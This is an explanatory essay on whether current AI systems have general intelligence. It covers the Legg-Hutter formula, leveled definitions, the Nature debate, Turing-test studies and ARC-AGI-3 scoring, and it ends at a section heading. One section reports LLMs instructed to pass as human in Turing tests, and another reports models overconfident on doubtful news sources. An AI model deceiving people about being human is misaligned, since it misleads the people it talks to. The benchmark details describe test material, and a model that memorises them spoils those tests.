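# Do current AI systems have general intelligence? The tests, the claims and the comparisons with living things

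## What general intelligence means and how the distance to it is judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that handles a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a human adult. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Joscha Bach, an early champion of the AGI idea, said that machines that must first take in the whole internet do not qualify, and that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*).

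More facts about Astra would not settle this dispute, because the parties are measuring different things. Explaining what each one measures requires a few terms.

### Models, agents and tests

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. At the start of training, these numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and has it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The developer then trains the network further, using examples of good answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for solving problems correctly. This turns the text predictor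 into a system that answers questions, works through problems step by step and uses software.

Once the model is on sale, its parameters normally stay fixed, or "frozen", so a user who corrects a mistake does not change them. The model can still adapt to the text it is given, which is called learning in context. If someone types in an invented word, its meaning and two sample sentences, the model will usually use the word properly for the rest of the conversation. It will not retain the word after that unless surrounding software has kept a note of it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and argue that a truly adaptive system must keep acquiring knowledge and retain it.

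An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. In current AI, it is usually a model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, reads the result and proposes the next action. The model only produces output, so other software has to carry out the actions, feed back the results and keep notes when the record grows too long. In a test, this software is called the harness.

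Harnesses complicate any statement about how intelligent "the model" is. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because companies often do not disclose how its components work and partly because people do not use a model without its tools. They acknowledge that, on this approach, a better harness makes a model more intelligent. This is rather like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Internet access also changes what a question about a historical event measures, from the model's memory to only its skill at searching.

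Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They have two well-known weaknesses. The first is contamination. If the tasks or their solutions were used in training, a high score may reflect recall. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved more than a quarter of a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded the development of the problems and had access to the test data. The second weakness is that a machine's high score may not indicate broader ability, even if every task is secret. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do much else that lawyers do, because these abilities tend to go together in people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,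 Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that the same score from a machine does not justify the same conclusion.

### From a dissenters' banner to a product claim

Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Science News dates the term to the mid-20th century, but apparently only the ambition is that old. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. It said that, besides being competent, an AGI should have some understanding and control of itself and should learn to solve problems unknown when it was created.

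The people who took up the term were unhappy that much of AI research was going into programs that did one thing well, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Mitchell told Scientific American that "AGI" was an attempt to recover the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a way of dismissing everybody else's work as trivial, though some of that work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

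The definition of general intelligence then narrowed. Early versions included physical skill. In one test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots improved slowly while software improved quickly, and most of the field narrowed the definition to what a person can do at a computer, then to the economically valuable part of that, according to Science News. Companies still disagree on how much a system must be able to do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three of their definitions: OpenAI's refers to most economically valuable work, Google's to most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's to all tasks. None of the three makes clear whether the system is being compared with the best human at the task, an average one or one picked at random.

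The term also mattered financially, because OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI contractual consequences. Leaked documents cited by Fletcher and Khan set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. That link was gone by the time Astra launched. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A company's statement about whether it has reached AGI may be right, but it is weak evidence when the company stands to gain from the verdict and also chooses the definition.

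### A formula for intelligence

The most exact definition of intelligence, which doesn't refer to jobs or exams, comes from Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they gathered informal definitions from psychologists and computer scientists, summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that summary mathematically.

Their setting has two parties, an agent and an environment, which take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1; the agent answers with an action. Rewards stand in for instructions because, as Legg and Hutter note, explaining a goal to a dog or a cat does not get one very far, whereas rewarding it does. The intelligence of an agent is then

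Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes everything seen, done and received so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. How the agent arrives at those probabilities does not matter.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
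- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some agreed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

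An invented example shows how the parts work together. Suppose there are only three environments. In one of them there are two buttons and only the left one pays. In another, the agent earns something whenever it presses a different button from last time. The remaining one is chess. Two agents face them: a chess program, whose output in the button games amounts to random pressing, and a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and repeats what paid. (Real complexities would be much larger than the ones below.)

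| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | V, chess program | V, simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Switching pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The chess program scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.188. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 + 0, or about 0.338, so it counts as clearly more intelligent. This agrees with what Legg and Hutter say about Deep Blue. They say it was superb in one complicated environment but would have been useless if the rules had changed, whereas Kasparov would have adapted and kept playing.

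A plain average of the three results, however, would put the chess program ahead by 0.67 to 0.60, so the ranking depends on the weights. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that intelligence tests already rely on it, since the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The ranking also depends on the reference computer. If its language contained chess as a one-bit command, chess would carry a weight of 1/2 and the chess program would win by 0.69 to 0.34. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable reference machines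 changes K by only a small constant, but each bit of that constant changes the weight by a factor of two.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. To establish K, one must prove that no shorter program describes the environment, which requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which. A search can therefore find a short description but cannot, in general, prove it is the shortest. Υ is also a sum of infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accept all this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. A practical test would have to estimate Υ from a sample of environments, which Legg and Veness (2011) attempted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

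The formula does provide a scale that isn't defined by reference to humans. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter. It weighs every possible environment and every possible future, and no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. Because much of the human brain serves human senses, they wonder whether a person might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

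### Breadth and level

In practice, most researchers still judge general intelligence by comparison with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg also co-wrote, distinguishes how wide a system's range is from how well it performs within that range, which people tend to conflate when they discuss AGI. Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

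Their grid has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows. Level 0 is no AI. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Deep Blue is in the narrow column at Virtuoso. The chatbots of 2023, among them ChatGPT and Google's Bard, were placed in the general column at Level 1, as "Emerging AGI", and every general box above that was empty. By this account, AGI existed in 2023, but only at its lowest level. Most people had used the word to mean something closer to Competent AGI, as Aguilera Briones (2026) remarks in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, and no public system had reached that level.

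The grid is hard to apply. Scientific American noted that the paper does not specify which tasks count, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human comparison. Morris called the choice of tasks an active area of research. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to sorting systems into two categories of generality. They treat generality as a matter of degree and propose five levels. A system's rating also depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question, but Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. A system that writes mediocre legal contracts would rank low among lawyers but near the top of the general population.

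### Performance, process and distance

Morris and colleagues, and later Burnell and colleagues, deliberately consider only whether a system performs as well as a person, not how it does so. In their view, physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required for it.

Whether the system succeeds by the right kind of process is a separate matter, as an example from Legg and Hutter shows. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Each yes wins the note at first, so by the thirteenth any sensible player says yes, but that yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and live, so a single success does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter's remedy is to add up results over so many environments that luck cancels out. A finite benchmark cannot do that, so critics ask whether the system reasoned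 or remembered. Much of this worry is a prediction that a memorised method should fail on unfamiliar problems, which anyone can check by setting some. Bach's objection is different, because a system that needed the whole internet to become competent would not satisfy him however well it did on new problems.

The third question is how many years or inventions separate present systems from one that would qualify. Benchmark scores don't measure this directly. A model that scores 90% is not nine-tenths of the way to AGI, because the missing tenth may need only more training or may need something not yet invented, such as a reliable way for a deployed model to keep what it learns. Estimates in years also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys, older than the current models, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and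 more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Taken literally, the two descriptions are close to equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart, which is a reason to doubt any single date.

There are other criteria for general intelligence besides Legg and Hutter's formula and the levels grid. Under the loosest, which is based only on results, a system qualifies if it outperforms people on many cognitive tasks. Under an economic criterion, it must be able to take over most paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a psychometric criterion, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across the abilities that psychologists test. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, judges a system by how efficiently it learns new skills. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, looks for adaptation to an environment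 when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Some people reject all such criteria. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

These differences change the verdict on whether a system has general intelligence. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the six families of definition applied, only the purely performance-based one supported the claim. The levels, psychometric and skill-acquisition families did not. The economic family gave no verdict because it required data on whether AI was replacing workers, and the sceptical position does not allow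 a yes-or-no answer. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the systems have improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts may not hold for Astra.

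## The argument that language models already have human-level intelligence

The case that current AI systems have general intelligence is strongest when performance is the only criterion. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in Nature on 2 February 2026, argues that performance should be the only criterion and concludes that AI already has human-level intelligence. The journal invited the opinion piece from Eddy Keming Chen (philosophy), Mikhail Belkin (data science), Leon Bergen (linguistics and computer science) and David Danks (data science and philosophy), all at the University of California San Diego.

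### The argument in six steps

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. From there, going by Johnson's account for the university and the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their reasoning takes six steps:

1. People have general intelligence. Some thinkers deny this, but Chen and colleagues set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.
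2. General intelligence means enough breadth and enough depth. Breadth is ability across many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within them. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases: a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.
3. It does not require perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual person has either. Nor does it require a human type of mind, or abilities beyond the human.
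4. People infer intelligence in one another from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same should go for machines.
5. The behaviour of LLMs meets this standard, and the evidence for them is stronger than what people usually accept for one another.
6. Therefore LLMs have general intelligence, in so far as individual people do.

The evidence for step 5 forms what Chen and colleagues call a cascade, in which each level demands more than the one before it.

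| Level | What a system has to show | Do leading LLMs reach it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed; few people reach it either |

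Step 3 rules out standards that nobody meets, and it is hard to fault. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that people are general at all, because their finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. If generality is about what a system could learn, Chen and colleagues cannot establish that LLMs have it by listing what they can already do.

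Chen and colleagues answer the standard objections briefly, often by pointing to a person, or an imagined being, with the same limitation. LLMs state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and perceptual illusions. LLMs have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and people would consider an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Some critics regard setting one's own goals as essential to intelligence, and LLMs do not do this, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, if one thinks of it as a system that answered correctly when asked. Critics also object that LLMs lack a model of the world, and Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Others call LLMs "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns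 from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. According to the summary in Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Chen and colleagues respond by citing new mathematical problems that LLMs have solved and skills that carry over between distant fields.

Some of these answers fit poorly with the definition. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Their reply about learning is weaker still. Critics object that children learn concepts from a few examples while LLMs need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That holds for chess because both masters have already learned it, but on unfamiliar tasks the speed of learning is a large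 part of the ability.

### The Turing-test experiments

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which, the machine passes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote the Nature essay) ran this game with current models. They released their first results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and added a longer experiment in the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The original experiments had 284 participants: 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each played eight rounds,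 four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then had to say which was human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games. The 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed had a median length of eight messages.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. All the LLMs received basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human in a Turing test, along with the rules of the game, recent news and facts that the human participants would know. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had instructions to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed every machine's reply according to the length of the messages, so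 that its speed would not reveal that it was a machine.

| Machine | Instructions | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games. Those conversations lasted only five minutes, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Its successor, GPT-5, won 59% of its games with the same persona, LLaMa again won 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%.

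These results show that an LLM with suitable instructions can pass for a human stranger in a short text chat. General gullibility does not explain them, because the same interrogators usually recognized ELIZA as a machine and each compared the machine directly with a real person. However, GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from people. Interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of its games, so they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. It matched their idea of a person better than the actual people did. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

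The test is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same, although only GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a legal contract. GPT-4.5's share doubled when its instructions changed, but its parameters, and so what it had learned, stayed the same. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the models won by making the mistakes a human would make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

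Jones and Bergen did not recruit expert interrogators, pay for correct verdicts or let the conversations run for hours, and any of these changes might lower the models' scores. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of ability in mathematics, planning or learning if no interrogator asked about them, and a low score would not show that a system lacks those abilities. Chen and colleagues' case therefore depends mainly on the expert level, where the evidence comes from examinations, competitions and hard problems.

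### Whether success on tests amounts to flexibility

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* challenges that evidence. It is the long version of a reply published in Nature by Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist; Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled conditions, and that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material. A model can then excel on the test but fail when the situation changes slightly. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models still answered correctly after the researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests that the models had not been using it. Small changes to the questions also made their answers unstable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large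 Language Models* (2026) mentions a related weakness, that LLMs sometimes fail at tasks even though the necessary information is already encoded in them.

This criticism does not imply that people lack intelligence. A student who has memorised last year's paper can also do well for the wrong reason, and examiners deal with that by changing the questions. The criticism could also be refuted, because anyone can give a model altered or wholly unfamiliar tasks and see whether it still performs well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence predates the models released since February 2026, so it cannot show that GPT-6 Astra has the same defect. Researchers have now given Astra games whose rules the player has to discover, which are a more direct test than another examination. If newer models learn such games about as readily as people do, this part of the reply becomes much weaker.

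Their economic evidence is less relevant, because even a capable system can bring low returns. They cite an estimate that automation by AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from AI. Low returns can mean that a system is unreliable, but also that firms have not reorganised their work or that people still have to check the output for legal reasons.

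Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study co-written by Quattrociocchi, LLMs and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was limited or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the LLMs tended to answer confidently.

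That difference is real, and the researchers found it by observing behaviour. They looked at doubtful cases and confidence as well as final ratings. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust a single score, but it does not show that behaviour in general is uninformative. Overconfidence alone also does not disqualify a system, since many people are overconfident, and a newer model could do better on the same cases.

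Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe what LLMs do as "statistical approximation", which can be read in two ways. It may mean that LLMs have learned patterns that hold for familiar cases and break down elsewhere, a prediction that new cases can test. Or it may mean that no system built by fitting statistics can be intelligent, in which case no performance could count against the claim. This reading might exclude people as well, since a child also learns from regularities in what it sees and hears. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly emphasize unfamiliar situations and reliability, which fits the first reading.

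Mathematics is a harder case for Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because LLMs have solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that these proofs mainly reflect fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and add that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. This is a fair caution against reading too much into a few proofs. But solving open problems with new techniques would be far too strict a requirement for general intelligence, since hardly anyone has solved one by any method. The caution also concerned isolated results in early 2026, and it weakens each time a newer model solves a harder problem.

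The critics' remaining complaints are that LLMs lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of work, and rely on people to set up tasks and check and correct the results. The last two are matters of degree, so better models can reduce both problems. Marcus has made some of his doubts precise in a bet with Miles Brundage on ten tasks. As for lasting goals, Chen and colleagues agree that LLMs do not form goals independently but deny that intelligence requires it.

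The charge that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI is partly right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing Legg and Hutter, say that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments. The 2007 book that Goertzel edited did include the requirement that an AGI learn to solve problems unknown when it was created, which a definition based on tasks people can already do can easily leave out. But the meaning had been changing long before 2026, for instance when most of the field stopped requiring physical skill. Citing Legg and Hutter is also awkward for anyone who wants to judge intelligence by more than behaviour, because their formula scores an agent only by the rewards it earns, regardless of how it chooses its actions.

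Chen and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that industry leaders have raised the standard by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which no one demands of an individual person. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, suggests that the question itself is flawed, because human-level intelligence is a collection of related abilities and the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. The post also objects that "AGI" brings to mind the superintelligent machines of science fiction, even though Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. Someone could accept every result Chen and colleagues cite, agree that LLMs are broadly competent, and still reasonably reserve the term AGI for a system that keeps learning.

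### Whether behaviour can tell intelligence from an imitation

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the definition itself, so better tests would not satisfy him. He finds it circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad, because a definition based on performance does not separate intelligence from a good simulation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would not help a miner tell gold from pyrite. The circularity charge is weaker, since Chen and colleagues name the domains they have in mind, and one can check whether a system does mathematics without first defining "cognitive".

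In Feser's own account, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He denies that computers do any of this. Using terms from the philosopher John Searle, he argues that they respond only to syntax, the physical form of symbols, and never to semantics, what the symbols mean, so a program handles the letters of "love" without having the concept. Because form and meaning usually go together, the output can look as if a thinking person wrote it. Feser compares this with stage magic. However good the illusion, the audience knows it isn't real magic, because the magician uses sleight of hand and misdirection.

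The comparison assumes that developers understand their LLMs as a magician understands a trick, which nobody has established. Developers know the training procedure and every arithmetic operation their model performs, but they only partly understand what its billions of parameters do together. According to Johnson, Leon Bergen says that the builders of these systems do not understand why they succeeded. Training rewards correct predictions and solutions without prescribing a method, so the fact that engineers designed the procedure does not settle whether the resulting model reasons or only appears to.

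Feser's point about syntax also seems to apply to brains. A neuron responds to electrical and chemical signals, not to what they mean. If sensitivity to physical properties alone rules out understanding, then a brain made of neurons seems unable to understand either. Feser can resist this conclusion by appealing to the traditional view of human nature he defends in *Immortal Souls*. Someone who believes that brains do the thinking cannot use that defence and needs another reason to treat computers differently.

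No observation could refute Feser's position, so neither the models released since February 2026 nor any later ones can weaken it. One reader asked whether there is anything specific he thinks a computer will never be able to do, but Feser presents his claim as a conceptual point about the methods computers use, and expressly not as a hypothesis that explains the evidence. Yet he uses evidence when it favours him. He says that AI programs make revealing mistakes because they do not understand what they are saying, and then that correcting those mistakes would only make the simulation more convincing. He should not treat the mistakes as evidence against understanding if he would not treat their correction as evidence for it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, also doubts that benchmark gains show general intelligence, but makes five predictions and states what result would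 prove each one wrong.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, made a version of the objection on Daily Nous that leaves more room for evidence. He imagines an enormous look-up table with a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. No one could build such a table. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, and even with only 26 letters and a space there are about 10^429 possible messages of that length, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this and replies that the table makes a conceptual point. He is right that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, but step 4 of the argument only needs them to be strong evidence of it. A system far too small to store all its answers must produce many of them in some other way.

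Maudlin's other argument is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues. Shoppers judge at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but they would be less sure if they knew that many people were busy making convincing imitations. Similarly, he says, anyone who infers intelligence from behaviour should consider how the behaviour came about. The inference is reasonable for people, and even for an alien that had evolved, but it is less secure for a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike text. This gives a reason other than prejudice for treating people and machines differently, without denying that people are intelligent. Better output alone would not persuade Maudlin, but discoveries about what happens inside the models could, because his standard is that a system should work in ways appropriately similar to people. The releases since February matter to his argument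 only to the extent that researchers find out how those models work.

Vannacci makes a stronger claim in a letter that Nature published in April 2026. He argues that human minds and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces judgement and understanding, so intelligence is the best available explanation of what people do. LLMs, in his view, are known to work by producing likely continuations of text, and anyone who attributes more to them must first show that this mechanism does not fully account for their behaviour. But a training goal does not explain what a system has learned in order to meet it. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners to survive and reproduce, but that does not explain how a person proves a theorem. Vannacci's rule also makes human intelligence depend on ignorance of the brain, because people would have to stop calling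 one another intelligent if neuroscientists explained everything people do in terms of cells and signals.

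## GPT-6 Astra and the test of learning unfamiliar games

Chen and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, however long it took to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, usually known as ARC Prize, which runs his benchmarks and a yearly competition. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) extends his definition to AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

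A high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence under this definition, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. A company that wants its model to do well at some type of puzzle can have the model invent variants, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the attempts that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle of that type will resemble one from training. The model can then solve it with little or no new learning, so its score reflects how much it has practiced.

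ARC Prize believes this happened to its own earlier benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept the scored puzzles secret. But when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to green and magenta in its reasoning, even though it received the grids as plain numbers and the prompt didn't mention colours or ARC. The model matched the numbers to the colours ARC uses for them, which strongly suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training.

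### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 simple video games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately different in their mechanics, so practice on the public games should help little. The official scores for commercial models come from a "semi-private" set of 55. A game goes as follows:

1. The software sends the agent a picture, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A language model receives it as text.
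2. The agent replies with one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell.
3. The game sends back the next picture. Nothing moves between turns, so the agent can think for as long as it likes.
4. When the agent meets the winning condition, the next level begins. Later levels combine what the player had to learn in earlier ones.

Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The instructions to the models in March began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covered only the format of the reply. The player has to experiment to learn what the actions do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to do it. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

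The designers made the games so that a player needs only a few basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green does not mean "go". This removes much of the advantage that a language model gets from training on text. The designers also checked that random play would almost never win a level after the easy opening ones.

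### How people set the standard

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The designers revised games that did not meet this requirement.

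ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that a few people out of ten solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. The selection also favours people because it left out games that were too hard for the testers, even if a machine might have found them easy.

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used, and takes the one in the middle as the human baseline. Those who gave up do not count, which makes the baseline a typical successful player. An AI system's score for a level is then

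(human baseline ÷ actions the AI used)²

Suppose the baseline is 30 actions. A system that finishes in 30 actions scores 100%. Finishing in 40 gives a score of (30/40)², or about 56%, and finishing in 60 gives 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, here 150 actions, where the score would be 4%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for blind trial and error. Reasoning doesn't lower the score, because only moves in the game count as actions. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, which can offset weaker levels of the same game but cannot raise the game's score above 100%.

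Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on up to 5, so the weights add up to 15. If a system scores 100%, 56% and 25% on the first three levels and fails the fourth, its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 56 + 3 × 25) ÷ 15, or about 19%. The final result is the average over all games, so a result of 19% does not mean that the system solved 19% of them.

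OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the estimate is plausible given how ARC Prize chose the baseline. Testers who fail a game's last levels lose most of its points, and those who are slower than the median successful player lose some points on every level.

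### From half a percent to nearly everything

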